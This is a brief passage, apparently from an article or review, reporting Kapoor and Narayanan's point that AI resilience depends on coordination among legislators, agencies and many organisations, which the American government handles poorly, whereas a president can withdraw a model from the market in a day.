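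Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has its own bottleneck. It requires legislators, agencies and thousands of separate organisations to act together. The American government is not good at coordinating them, whereas a president can take a model off the market in a day.
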